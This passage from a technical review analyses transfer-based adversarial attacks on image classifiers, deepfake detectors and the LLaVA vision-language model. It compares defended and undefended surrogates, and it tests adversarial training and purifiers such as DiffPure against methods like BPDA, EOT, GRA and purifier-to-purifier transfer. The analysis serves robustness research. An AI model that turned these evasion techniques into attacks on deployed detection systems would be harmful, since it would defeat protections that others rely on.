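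This also fits Springer and colleagues' earlier finding that success against adversarially trained targets rises with the surrogate's training budget. Their budgets started at zero, and their surrogates shared one architecture and training recipe. The RobustBench classifiers all have some robustness to begin with and differ in design and training, which could easily hide a modest effect.

### Should the defender keep the defence secret?

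If the attacker gains by matching the target, a defender might gain by not revealing whether there is a defence. Fenaux and colleagues model this as a game in which the attacker chooses a defended or undefended surrogate and the defender chooses a defended or undefended target. The attacker's payoff is the target's total error under attack, in per cent. For VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, the payoffs are:

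| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 58.2 | 30.0 |
| Defended surrogate | 34.8 | 36.4 |

Each side's best choice depends on what the other does. If the attacker always used a defended surrogate, the defender would do slightly better without a defence (34.8% error rather than 36.4%), but the attacker would then switch to an undefended surrogate and raise the error to 58.2%. In equilibrium, both sides randomize. The defender uses the undefended classifier 21.5% of the time, the attacker uses the undefended surrogate 5.3% of the time, and the expected error is 36.07%. A defender who has to commit openly to one classifier does best with the defended one, which has an error of 36.41%, 0.34 points higher than in equilibrium.

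Openness helped the attacker in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points. When the attacker can also choose among the nine attacks, openness gives no advantage on CIFAR-10 and an advantage of 0.18 points on ImageNet.

These losses are small, and in this example they come from a difference in accuracy on clean images, of which the undefended ImageNet classifiers mislabel 24.2% and the defended ones 28.3%. VNI-FGSM with a defended surrogate raises error more on the undefended targets (10.6 points against 8.1), but their total error is still slightly lower because they start from a lower base. If the payoff were the rise in error, the defended classifier would be the better choice whatever the attacker did, and the defender would have no reason to randomize. A defender can reasonably care about total error, but the game also assumes that every image is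 attacked. The practical lesson is probably the weaker one that an attacker who wrongly assumes there is no defence does much less damage, with the defended classifiers' error reaching 30.0% instead of 36.4% here, and 15.7% instead of 29.5% on CIFAR-10.

### The same architecture with and without adversarial training

Averages over many classifiers leave open how much of the effect comes from the defence, since defended classifiers on RobustBench may also resemble one another in design. Wang and colleagues kept the architecture fixed by using two versions of ResNet-50, one undefended and one adversarially trained. They tested 500 ImageNet-style photographs that every classifier in the comparison labelled correctly, so the success rate and the rise in error are the same thing. These are the success rates of PGD at 4/255:

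| Surrogate | Undefended ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-50 | 100% | 0.4% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 5.6% | 32.2% |

The 0.4% is two images out of 500. Six attacks designed for transfer did little better with the undefended surrogate, and the best of them, OPS, fooled the defended version on 2.2% of images. White-box PGD on the defended version found successful perturbations for almost a third of the images within the same budget, but the undefended surrogate's gradient rarely leads to them.

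The 100% is a white-box result, because the surrogate and the target are the same network, so the drop to 0.4% combines the effect of the defence with the effect of changing the parameters at all. A second undefended ResNet-50 with a different random start would separate the two effects, but this control is missing. PGD also transferred badly to undefended classifiers of other designs. On average, examples crafted on the undefended ResNet-50 fooled ConvNeXt-B (a newer convolutional network) and ViT-B and Swin-B (both transformers) on only 2.8% of images with PGD and 14.3% with OPS.

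These numbers are much lower than the 33-point average that Fenaux and colleagues found between undefended ImageNet classifiers at the same budget. Plain PGD is a weak transfer attack, but that can't fully explain the gap, since OPS alone reached 43.7 points in their experiment. Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of surrogates and targets, since Wang and colleagues used a single older convolutional surrogate against three newer designs.

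Results for defended targets vary much less between studies. In Djilani and colleagues' experiments, also on ImageNet at 4/255, LGV's success rate fell from 87.39% to 2.17% when the target had a fairly simple adversarial-training defence from 2020. They count only attacks that change the target's answer, so the figure excludes mistakes the target makes anyway. Fenaux and colleagues measured a similar rise of 1.9 points for LGV against their defended ImageNet targets, despite using different counting rules and targets.

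### Transfer between adversarially trained classifiers

Wang and colleagues then attacked each of four adversarially trained classifiers (ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B) with examples made on the other three. PGD at 4/255 succeeded on 5.8% of images on average. The lowest rate was 1.4%, from ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt-B, and the highest was 13.6%, from Swin-B to ViT-B.

Six per cent looks harmless, and in absolute terms it is a small risk. But these targets are hard to fool even with full access. White-box PGD succeeded on between 14.2% and 42.0% of images. Wang and colleagues therefore also divide the transfer rate by the white-box rate on the same target:

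$$\text{normalized transfer rate} = \frac{\text{success of the transferred attack}}{\text{success of the white-box attack on the target}}$$

For Swin-B to ViT-B, this gives 13.6 / 42.0, or 32%, so the transferred attack achieved about a third of what an attacker with the target's parameters could. For examples transferred from the undefended ResNet-50 to its defended version, it gives 0.4 / 32.2, or about 1%. This supports the view that adversarially trained classifiers share weaknesses, but it also shows that they share only part of a small set, at least at this budget.

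OPS was no better than PGD here, averaging 5.9%, although it was five times as effective as PGD between undefended classifiers. At 16/255, OPS was again more effective, with 48.5% against PGD's 37.2%. The ranking of attacks at one budget therefore may not hold at another.

Djilani and colleagues found a gain of similar size from choosing a robust surrogate, which raised the success rate by 6.49 percentage points on average across their attacks and targets. So on ImageNet at 4/255, an attacker with a robust surrogate can expect to fool a robust target on between a few per cent and a little over 10 per cent of the images the target would otherwise classify correctly.

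### Vision-language models

The same pattern appears in LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that answers questions about pictures. Its image encoder turns the picture into a list of numbers, a small network called a projector converts these into input for the language model, and the language model writes the answer. Wang and colleagues changed only the encoder, comparing CLIP, which has no defence, with FARE, TeCoA and SimCLIP, three adversarially trained versions with the same architecture.

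The attack changed only the image, not the question. It raised the loss on the correct answer. This loss is the negative sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens (words or pieces of words). An attack counted as successful if the system then gave a wrong answer to a question it had previously answered correctly.

| Surrogate encoder → target encoder | Success at 4/255 | Success at 16/255 |
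|---|---|---|
| CLIP → CLIP (white-box) | 35.0% | 39.6% |
| CLIP → robust encoders | 0.0–0.6% | 0.4–0.8% |
| Robust encoders → CLIP | 0.8–2.4% | 28.2–31.0% |
| Robust encoder → another robust encoder | 6.0–11.8% | 23.8–34.8% |
| Robust encoder → itself (white-box) | 12.8–13.8% | 33.2–35.8% |

Examples made on CLIP are ineffective against the robust encoders, even at four times the smaller budget. For some pairs of robust encoders, examples made on one fool the other almost as often as a white-box attack does. For example, at 4/255, examples made on SimCLIP had a success rate of 11.8% against FARE, compared with 13.8% for a white-box attack on FARE.

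The shared language model and projector may make transfer easier than between two independent systems. But they can't explain the difference between the rows, because CLIP uses the same ones as the robust encoders. The modest white-box rates at 16/255 suggest some kind of ceiling, perhaps because the language model can guess many of the answers from the question alone.

### Attacks well beyond the training budget

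Awad and colleagues report far more dramatic numbers. They adversarially trained 36 architectures on ImageNet and selected four small ones as surrogates and eight large ones as targets, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. They made the examples from 2,000 images with a budget of 16/255, using an attack called momentum integrated gradients. It replaces the gradient at the image with an average of gradients on the way from a black image $b$ to the actual image $x$:

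$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i)\cdot\frac{1}{s}\sum_{k=1}^{s}\frac{\partial f\big(b+\tfrac{k}{s}(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

With $s = 20$, the attack averages over 20 brightness levels, then takes momentum steps like MI-FGSM. The averaging gives more weight to pixels that affect the classifier's answer overall, rather than only under small changes to the image.

Awad and colleagues also report each target's accuracy on clean images in their full results. It averages 78.3% for the undefended targets and 64.3% for the adversarially trained ones. Readers can use these figures to calculate how much accuracy the attack removed.

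| Surrogate | Target | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Points lost | Share of clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Undefended | 78.3% | 32.9% | 45.4 | 58% |
| Adversarially trained | Undefended | 78.3% | 26.6% | 51.7 | 66% |
| Undefended | Adversarially trained | 64.3% | 48.1% | 16.2 | 25% |
| Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained | 64.3% | 13.2% | 51.2 | 80% |

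Awad and colleagues find the accuracy of 13.2% their most striking result, and they conclude that robust surrogates attack robust targets even more effectively than they attack undefended targets. The clean accuracies weaken that comparison, because robust surrogates removed about 51 points of accuracy from both kinds of target, and the robust targets ended lower because they had started 14 points lower. The robust targets did lose a larger share of their clean accuracy.

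However, examples from robust surrogates fooled robust targets more often than examples from undefended surrogates did, for every pair of architectures. The least successful robust surrogate left its target with 27.8% accuracy, while the most successful undefended one left its target with 38.9%. Transfer was strongest within an architecture family. On average, examples from robust convolutional networks left other robust convolutional networks with 9.0% accuracy and robust transformers with 19%, while examples from robust transformers left robust convolutional networks with 24%.

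This result may not generalize to other adversarially trained classifiers. Awad and colleagues trained theirs with a budget of only 2/255, an eighth of the attack's, and the training objective does not ensure robustness to perturbations that large. They also used a faster variant called free adversarial training, which updates the perturbation and the parameters with the same gradient computation. White-box PGD at 4/255 cut their classifiers' accuracy to between 6% and 19%. Classifiers trained for 4/255 are more robust. When Wang and colleagues attacked RobustBench classifiers at 16/255 with examples made on other robust classifiers, PGD fooled them on 37.2% of images.

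Surprisingly, examples crafted on the undefended surrogates removed only a quarter of the robust targets' accuracy, even at eight times the training budget.

### Which surrogate works better against undefended targets?

The two large studies seem to contradict each other on whether undefended surrogates work better. Fenaux and colleagues found that undefended surrogates beat the best defended surrogate against undefended targets, by 25 points on ImageNet and 49 on CIFAR-10. Awad and colleagues found robust surrogates better by 6 points, and Jiang and Chen found them better by 32 points on ImageNet.

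The perturbation budget is the most likely reason. Fenaux and colleagues' ImageNet experiments allowed 4/255, while the other two studies allowed 16/255. A robust surrogate relies mainly on features that small perturbations barely affect, so its gradient points toward changes that the attacker can't make large enough at 4/255. The perturbation often fails even on the surrogate. In Wang and colleagues' tests, white-box PGD fooled robust classifiers on 14% to 42% of images at 4/255 and on 63% to 95% at 16/255. A larger budget lets the attacker alter robust features, which undefended targets also use.

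The vision-language results are the cleanest evidence that the budget matters a great deal for robust surrogates, because the encoders are the same and only the budget changes. Examples made on the robust encoders fooled CLIP at most 2.4% of the time at 4/255 and about 30% of the time at 16/255. The test included only one undefended encoder, so it can't establish the budget at which robust surrogates overtake undefended ones.

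Wang and colleagues' classifier results suggest the same, but the attacks differ in surrogate and targets as well as perturbation budget. PGD examples crafted on a robust Swin-B at 16/255 fooled four undefended classifiers on an average of 78.5% of images, while those crafted on a robust ResNet-50 at 4/255 fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on 5.6%. The first average includes an undefended Swin-B, which was fooled on 95.6% of images. Without it, the average is 72.8%.

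Wang and colleagues are suspicious of such high rates because a budget of 16/255 may damage the image enough to confuse any classifier. But in their own experiments, PGD on an undefended ResNet-50 with the same budget fooled other undefended classifiers only 6.2% of the time, so what the perturbation changes matters as well as its size. Robust surrogates may still produce changes that would also make some of the images harder for people to recognize, and none of these experiments included human viewers.

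A large budget does not always favour the robust surrogate, either. At 16/255, OPS on an undefended ConvNeXt-B fooled the other three undefended classifiers on 95.5% of images, more than PGD on the robust Swin-B did. Awad and colleagues tested 32 pairs with undefended targets, and the undefended surrogate did better in five. Three of these were within one architecture family, such as DenseNet121 against DenseNet201, and a fourth was EfficientNet-B0 against a network that borrows parts of its design. An attacker who knows the target's architecture and that it has no defence may therefore do best with an undefended surrogate of related design, but one who knows neither has good reason to use a robust surrogate if the budget is large.

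### Slightly robust surrogates

Springer and colleagues proposed in 2021 that slightly robust classifiers are the best surrogates for attacking undefended targets, and their largest gains were against transformers. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, their targeted attack made ViT, a transformer classifier, give the chosen wrong label 3.9% of the time when the examples were crafted on an undefended ResNet-50, and 33.4% of the time when they were crafted on a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 0.1. For CLIP the rates were 0.4% and 11.2%, and raising the training budget to 1 increased the latter to 26.7%. Convolutional targets were generally most vulnerable when the surrogate's training budget was about 0.1.

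Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, explain the peak as a trade-off between gradient similarity and smoothness. A surrogate is smooth if its gradient changes little as the image moves. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

$$\nabla_x L_s(x+\delta) \approx \nabla_x L_s(x) + H\delta,$$

where the Hessian $H$ is the table of second derivatives of the surrogate's loss. Zhang and colleagues measure smoothness by the largest eigenvalue of $H$, which is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change in any direction; a smaller value means a smoother surrogate. On CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet, a larger training budget made surrogates steadily smoother, but their gradients agreed less and less with those of undefended targets. At small training budgets the gain in smoothness outweighs the loss of similarity, and later the loss wins.

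They attribute the loss of gradient similarity to the training data. Adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, the thin region of input space that contains real images, so an adversarially trained model learns from a shifted set of images. To test this explanation, they tried four common techniques that alter the training images or labels, including pasting pieces of one picture into another. All four reduced gradient similarity and made transfer worse. This is consistent with their hypothesis, but it doesn't show that adversarial training reduces similarity for the same reason.

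If the attacker adversarially trains the surrogate to make it smoother, there may be a way to get that smoothness without making the surrogate less similar to the target. Zhang and colleagues combined a penalty on the surrogate's input gradient with sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that looks for parameters whose neighbours also have low loss, and obtained better surrogates than existing methods did. However, their main analysis assumes an undefended target. When the target is adversarially trained, a robust surrogate is more similar to it as well as smoother, so the trade-off that produces the peak should largely disappear. That would explain why Springer and colleagues saw success against robust targets keep rising.

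### A test outside object recognition

All the classifiers so far name the object in a picture. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) tested five detectors that decide whether a face is real or a deepfake, which is a face generated or altered with AI. They made every adversarial example on an undefended detector using PGD, FGSM or FPBA, with a budget of 9/255. FPBA also exploits patterns in the image's frequencies.

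Undefended detectors were very vulnerable to transferred examples. When the surrogate and the target had different architectures, the three attacks succeeded on 68.7% of images on average, and PGD alone succeeded on 89.8%.

For the defended versions, Serrano and colleagues trained each detector from scratch on 80% clean and 20% adversarial images. They prepared the adversarial images in advance, whereas Mądry and colleagues made new ones during training. The table shows average success rates across different architectures, first on new images from FaceForensics++, the collection used for training, and then on Celeb-DF-V2, which was made with another face-swapping method.

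| Adversarial images in the target's training | FaceForensics++ | Celeb-DF-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7% | 55.8% |
| PGD, made on the target's own architecture | 34.2% | 59.9% |
| PGD, made on several architectures | 14.4% | 54.1% |
| All three attacks, made on all the architectures | 6.2% | 57.0% |

The defence works well on familiar data, and better when the training examples are varied. The 6.2% is a best case, because the same three attacks and the same surrogates produced both the training and the test examples. When Serrano and colleagues left one attack out of training and tested with it, it succeeded between 38.9% and 39.9% of the time. These detectors were trained only on examples from their own architecture, so the lack of variety in surrogates may also have raised the success rates. Still, PGD succeeded less than half as often as it did against undefended detectors.

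On Celeb-DF-V2, adversarial training gave almost no benefit. The best training mixture lowered the attack success rate to 48.9%, while training on FGSM examples alone raised it to 66.0%. Serrano and colleagues take this as a sign that adversarial training can make detectors more vulnerable when the data change, perhaps because they overfit to the artefacts of particular attacks.

The main problem there may be the images rather than the attack. The surrogates and targets had all trained on FaceForensics++, so only the attacked images changed, and the detectors do worse on those images even without an attack. On unattacked images, the undefended detectors' AUC (the probability that a detector ranks a random fake as more suspicious than a random real image) was 95.4% for FaceForensics++ and 79.8% for Celeb-DF-V2. The success rate counts every misclassified image, so a detector that guessed at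 random would give the attack a 50% success rate. Serrano and colleagues do not give the error rate on clean Celeb-DF-V2 images, so readers cannot tell how many of the mistakes the perturbations caused.

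## Does input preprocessing stop transferred examples?

Input preprocessing, the other main defence, uses a purifier to clean each image before an ordinary classifier receives it. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, the best purifiers remove almost all the effect of plain PGD examples made on the undefended classifier. They do much worse against newer transfer attacks at 16/255, and they often fail even at 4/255 against examples made through another purifier.

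### From blurring to learned denoisers

Adversarial perturbations often change neighbouring pixels in different directions, so the simplest defence is to average nearby pixels. A mean filter replaces each pixel with the average of a small square around it, and a Gaussian blur gives nearer pixels more weight. JPEG compression describes each small block of the image as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern, which discards most of the fine detail.

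Hanrui Wang and colleagues attacked an undefended ResNet-50 with PGD at 4/255, then put different preprocessing steps in front of it. The attack fooled the classifier on every image without preprocessing, on 31.4% with a mean filter, and on 19.4% with strong JPEG compression. Some of those errors come from the preprocessing itself, because the classifier also mislabels 13.0% of clean images after the filter and 10.6% after JPEG.

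How much JPEG compression helps depends on the classifier. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) crafted PGD examples on undefended ImageNet classifiers and then added compression as a defense. At a perturbation size of 4/255, accuracy with JPEG fell from 70.3% to 65.7% for ResNet-50 and from 74.8% to 36.9% for ViT. At 16/255, it was 49.5% for ResNet-50 and 1.7% for ViT.

Random resizing and padding resizes the image by a random amount and surrounds it with a border of random width, so the perturbation no longer lines up with the pixels it was made for. Attackers use the same operation in transfer attacks such as DIM to find perturbations that survive these shifts.

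Learned denoisers are neural networks that remove perturbations. The high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD) is trained on pairs of clean and attacked images. Its training penalizes differences between the classifier's internal features for the denoised image and for the clean one, so it mainly learns to remove changes that affect the classifier. The neural representation purifier (NRP) is trained on perturbations that distort a network's internal features as much as possible, and needs no labels. Both may miss kinds of perturbation that were not in their training data.

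### How DiffPure works

Purification with a diffusion model needs no adversarial examples in training. The model learns what real images look like by learning to reverse a process that gradually turns them into noise. Time in this process runs from 0 (the image) to 1 (pure noise). *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds noise to the attacked image up to a small time $t^*$ and then uses the model to remove it.

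The way in takes one calculation:

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{a}\,x^{\mathrm{adv}} + \sqrt{1-a}\,z, \qquad a = \exp\Big(-\int_0^{t^*}\beta(s)\,ds\Big)$$

Here $z$ is a list of random numbers from a standard normal distribution, and the schedule $\beta$ sets how fast noise enters. On ImageNet, Nie and colleagues used $t^* = 0.15$. With the usual schedule, in which $\beta$ rises from 0.1 to 20, $a$ is about 0.79. On a brightness scale from −1 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.46, while a perturbation of 4/255 is about 0.03. The noise at each pixel is about 16 times larger than the perturbation.

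The way back takes many small steps. Each one, of length $h$, is

$$x_{t-h} = x_t + \tfrac{h}{2}\,\beta(t)\big[x_t + 2\,s_\theta(x_t,t)\big] + \sqrt{h\,\beta(t)}\;z_t,$$

where $s_\theta$ is the diffusion model's estimate of the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable, and $z_t$ is fresh noise. With $h = 0.001$, the return from 0.15 takes 150 steps. The fresh noise means that purifying the same image twice gives slightly different results.

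Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and attacked images grow steadily more alike as noise is added, but not that they are indistinguishable at the $t^*$ in use. A perturbation is one fixed pattern spread over about 150,000 brightness values, and random noise mostly cancels out along any such pattern. If every value moves by the full 4/255, the pattern as a whole is still more than 20 times stronger than the noise's component along it. DiffPure therefore works only if the diffusion model removes the pattern along with the noise. A perturbation that resembles real image content may survive purification, and the natural attacks discussed later are meant to exploit this.

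The choice of $t^*$ is a compromise. Too little noise leaves the perturbation intact, and too much destroys the object in the picture. A second theorem bounds the distance between the purified image $\hat{x}$ and the clean one. With high probability,

$$\|\hat{x} - x\|_2 \le \|\delta\|_2 + C_1\sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1} + C_2\,\gamma, \qquad \gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_0^{t^*}\beta(s)\,ds,$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ do not depend on $t^*$. The last two terms grow with $t^*$, so the bound explains the cost of too much noise. It does not explain the benefit, because the perturbation's full size stays in it whatever the noise level. The evidence for a benefit is experimental. On CIFAR-10, raising $t^*$ from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered clean accuracy from 91.0% to 89.0% but raised accuracy under an attack designed for purifiers from 77.4% to 81.4%.

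DiffPure is very effective against attackers who ignore it. Nie and colleagues ran AutoAttack at 4/255 on an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50, and its accuracy fell to zero. With DiffPure in front, accuracy on the same adversarial images was 67.0%, compared with 67.8% on clean images. When the attack took DiffPure into account, accuracy fell to 40.9%.

Randomised smoothing, a related defence, also adds noise but doesn't try to rebuild the image. It classifies many noisy copies of the image and returns the most common label. If the vote is decisive enough, no perturbation below a certain ℓ2 size can change the result. None of the other preprocessing defences here offers this guarantee, but it covers only small perturbations.

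### Stronger attacks on the undefended classifier

AutoAttack and PGD maximize loss on the surrogate and aren't designed to transfer. In their TransferAttack benchmark, Xiaosen Wang and colleagues tested more than a hundred attacks that are designed to transfer. For most of these attacks, they generated the examples on an undefended ResNet-50 from 1,000 ImageNet-style images, with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

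The table gives success rates for six of these attacks. I-FGSM is PGD without the random start. BSR shuffles and rotates blocks of the image before each gradient computation. The second column shows the average success rate over the seven undefended targets other than the surrogate, and the last column shows the rate against an adversarially trained classifier for comparison.

| Attack | Undefended targets | HGD | NRP | Randomised smoothing | DiffPure | Adversarially trained |
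|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 19.6% | 5.9% | 42.3% | 26.2% | 8.7% | 39.7% |
| MI-FGSM (momentum) | 34.3% | 17.9% | 58.5% | 27.4% | 13.3% | 40.6% |
| TIM | 31.1% | 25.4% | 56.6% | 32.5% | 32.3% | 41.7% |
| GRA | 71.7% | 73.6% | 75.4% | 43.1% | 41.3% | 49.7% |
| BSR | 84.5% | 84.7% | 76.3% | 33.2% | 32.4% | 44.8% |
| OPS | 96.5% | 98.1% | 92.5% | 69.4% | 88.9% | 60.9% |

HGD performs very well against I-FGSM, but against the stronger attacks it does no better than having no defence. DiffPure holds up against stronger attacks than HGD does, but OPS still fools it on almost nine in ten images. The adversarially trained classifier makes many more mistakes to begin with, but its error rate varies far less between attacks, and it does much better than DiffPure against OPS.

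These rates include images that the target would have mislabelled anyway, and the benchmark does not list error rates on clean images. Each defence's clean error rate is probably no higher, roughly, than the success rate of the weakest attack on it, because a perturbation seldom corrects more labels than it spoils. That success rate is 1.4% for HGD, 8.4% for DiffPure and 26.2% for randomised smoothing. GRA therefore raised the error rate by about 72 percentage points or more against HGD and 33 or more against DiffPure, but possibly by as little as 17 against randomised smoothing.

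### Why GRA transfers better

GRA, the gradient relevance attack, differs from I-FGSM in where it measures the gradient. At every step it also computes gradients at several random points near the current image and uses their average,

$$\bar{g} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x L(\theta, x_t + u_i, y),$$

to correct the gradient at the image itself. The $u_i$ are small random shifts. GRA also reduces the step for pixels whose gradient keeps changing sign.

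Suppose the surrogate's gradient for one pixel is +3 at the current image but −1, −2, −1 and −2 at four nearby images. I-FGSM raises the pixel because it uses only the gradient at the current image. An attack that uses the average over all five images, −0.6, lowers it. The +3 is specific to the surrogate at that image, and another classifier is unlikely to share it.

The same averaging probably helps against preprocessing. Every cleaning step moves the image a little before the classifier receives it, so a perturbation is more likely to work if it raises the loss throughout a neighbourhood rather than only at one exact point. GRA also uses momentum, but momentum alone reached only 13.3% against DiffPure. Two other attacks that sample the neighbourhood of the image, PGN and MEF, reached 44.5% and 44.3%, which suggests that the sampling accounts for most of the gain. Even single-step FGSM beat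 I-FGSM against DiffPure, 15.8% to 8.7%, although it fooled the surrogate only half as often.

Attackers had found another way past preprocessing several years earlier. In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019), Dong and colleagues looked for perturbations that still work when the image shifts by a few pixels. Computing a gradient for every shifted copy would be slow, so their method, TIM, blurs the gradient of the unshifted image, which has nearly the same effect. They reported that their best attack had an average success rate of 82% against eight defences of the time.

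In the benchmark, adding TIM to the momentum attack slightly lowered success against undefended targets, from 34.3% to 31.1%, but more than doubled it against DiffPure, from 13.3% to 32.3%. TIM blurs the gradient, so the attack changes the image in smooth patches instead of pixel by pixel, and cleaning removes smooth patches less easily. BSR beats GRA against undefended targets and HGD but loses to GRA against DiffPure and randomised smoothing. A ranking of attacks on undefended classifiers is therefore a poor guide to which one will get past a purifier.

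Targeted attacks can get past HGD, but they nearly always fail against NRP, randomised smoothing and DiffPure. L2T, the most successful attack on undefended targets, produced the chosen label on 86.8% of images against HGD but on only 2.9% against DiffPure and 2.7% against NRP. The exception is OPS, which oddly did better against DiffPure (39.1%) than against any undefended target other than its surrogate (at most 34.3%), a result that needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

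### Gradient masking and how attackers get around it

An attacker who knows about the preprocessing can run PGD on the whole system, $f(t(x))$. This often fails at first because the gradient is missing or unreliable. JPEG's rounding gives no usable gradient, random steps give a different one on each run, and long chains of calculations can produce gradients that are mostly numerical noise. This is called gradient masking, because adversarial examples still exist nearby but the gradient doesn't lead to them.

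There are two standard remedies. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real defence when it computes the classifier's answer, and replaces it with something smoother when it computes the gradient. The simplest replacement treats the cleaned image as if it were the original, which gives

$$\nabla_x L\big(f(t(x)), y\big) \approx \nabla_u L\big(f(u), y\big)\Big|_{u=t(x)}.$$

The attacker cleans the image, takes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned version and applies it to the uncleaned one. A more elaborate attack trains a neural network to imitate the defence and uses that network's gradient.

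Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with randomness. The attacker runs the defence $K$ times, with random choices $\omega_1, \dots, \omega_K$, and averages the gradients:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_x L\big(f(t(x;\omega_k)), y\big)$$

A perturbation that follows this average works for most of the defence's random choices, such as how it resizes and pads the image.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner made both remedies standard with *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They examined nine recently published defences and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Their attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. Räber and colleagues describe an earlier example from 2017, when one group presented JPEG as a very effective defence and another bypassed it with a differentiable version of JPEG.

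Räber and colleagues tested Hyperprior, a compression method based on neural networks, in front of ResNet-50. White-box PGD at 4/255 left accuracy at 78.8%, no lower than on clean images. PGD examples made on the bare classifier, without knowledge of the defence, cut accuracy to 48.8%, and BPDA with an imitation network cut it to 1.0%. A transferred attack should not beat a white-box one, so when it does, the white-box gradient is probably useless. To confirm this, Räber and colleagues replaced Hyperprior's gradient with random numbers, and white-box PGD worked about as well as before.

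Repeating a defence can also make it look more robust than it is. Against 50 rounds of JPEG compression, PGD with gradients taken through all 50 rounds left accuracy at 67.9% at a budget of 8/255. PGD with gradients taken through only one round cut accuracy to 7.1% against the same 50-round defence.

DiffPure is harder to judge. Storing all 150 steps to compute a gradient takes too much memory, so Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which recomputes the steps in reverse order, and averaged over 20 random runs. They also tried Square Attack, which queries the target and needs no gradients. If masking were protecting DiffPure, Square Attack should have done better than the gradient attack, but it left ImageNet accuracy at 62.9%, compared with 40.9% for the gradient attack. This rules out the most blatant kind of masking, but a gradient attack can beat Square Attack even when its gradients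 are far from the best available.

The simple form of BPDA is also inconclusive, because it assumes that cleaning barely changes the image. That is roughly true of blurring and JPEG compression, but Hanrui Wang and colleagues found that diffusion purifiers alter even clean images considerably, which makes the approximation inaccurate.

### Attacking one purifier through another

An attacker doesn't need the gradient of the purifier in use if examples crafted on a faster purifier transfer to it. Hanrui Wang and colleagues tested this with a method they call PGDTransfer. Their surrogate ran images through DDIM, a fast way of running a diffusion model, cut to three denoising steps, and then through an undefended ResNet-50. They ran 40 steps of PGD through this surrogate at 4/255, averaging each gradient over five random runs, and then tried the images on eight other preprocessing defences. MimicDiffusion,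 ContrastDiff, DCDefense and SSNI in the table are newer diffusion purifiers.

| Target | Error on clean images | PGD on the bare classifier | PGD through a mean filter | PGD through DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preprocessing | 0% | 100% | 51.4% | 87.6% |
| Mean filter | 13.0% | 31.4% | 100% (white-box) | 94.2% |
| Gaussian noise and blur | 11.0% | 32.8% | 100% | 96.2% |
| JPEG | 10.6% | 19.4% | 35.8% | 82.2% |
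| DiffPure | 4.8% | 6.0% | 7.4% | 63.6% |
| MimicDiffusion | 7.6% | 24.8% | 44.4% | 80.8% |
| ContrastDiff | 4.6% | 5.0% | 8.8% | 58.0% |
| DCDefense | 4.4% | 6.0% | 9.8% | 69.6% |
| SSNI | 2.2% | 6.2% | 13.2% | 91.2% |

The error on clean images matters for the third column. Hanrui Wang and colleagues write that they kept only images that every system labelled correctly, but their clean accuracies are 100% only without preprocessing, so they seem to have filtered using only the undefended classifier. If so, ordinary PGD raised DiffPure's error by about one percentage point, which agrees well with Nie and colleagues' AutoAttack result. PGD through DDIM raised it by almost 59 points.

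The reported average of 80.4% for PGDTransfer includes the target with no preprocessing. Without that target, the average over the eight defences is 79.5%, compared with 16.5% for ordinary PGD.

This is consistent with the finding that examples made on undefended surrogates rarely get past DiffPure at 4/255, because the surrogate here is itself defended. The attacker has prepared for purification, just not the kind the target uses. As with adversarially trained classifiers, examples transfer better to a defended target when the surrogate is also defended. The surrogate's defence also has to be good enough. Examples made through a mean filter got past other blurring defences almost every time but fooled DiffPure on only 7.4% of images, since a diffusion model removes much of what a blur lets through.

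The attacker also had a large advantage in every row of the table, because the surrogate purifier and every target purifier fed the same ResNet-50, with the same parameters. In effect, the attack was white-box for the classifier and had to transfer only across the preprocessing. Hanrui Wang and colleagues did this deliberately, to isolate the purifiers, and they point out that a shared classifier does not make transfer inevitable, as the mean filter's failure shows. That is a fair defence of the experiment, but it does not establish how well the attack would work on a system with an unknown classifier. Success would probably be much lower, since PGD examples made on ResNet-50 at this budget rarely fooled even undefended classifiers of other designs.

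The setup resembles a common situation in which a company downloads a public classifier and adds a private purifier. The company may expect to be protected by keeping the purifier secret, but these results suggest that it won't be.

A larger perturbation budget helped the attacker much more than extra computation. With one random run per gradient, success against DiffPure was 49.0%. Five runs raised it to 63.6% and ten to 67.4%, but ten runs also increased the time per image from 2.3 to 21.4 minutes. Raising the budget to 8/255 gave 97.8% success, and 16/255 gave 100%. Such high rates could mean that the perturbation ruins the image. Targeted attacks are a good check, since general damage seldom produces one particular wrong label. At 16/255, PGD through DDIM produced the chosen label on 66.0% of images against DiffPure, and ordinary PGD produced it on none.

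None of these studies combines the two approaches, for example by testing GRA or OPS against DiffPure at 4/255. OPS's 88.9% at 16/255 shows that an attacker with a large budget doesn't need a defended surrogate. Whether that holds at 4/255 is unknown.

### Are realistic reconstructions harder to attack?

Räber and colleagues are more optimistic about one kind of preprocessing. A compression method can aim for low distortion, which means staying close to the original pixel by pixel, or for realism, which means producing images that could pass for real photographs. They define realism as

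$$\mathcal{R} = -d(p_{\hat{X}}, p_X),$$

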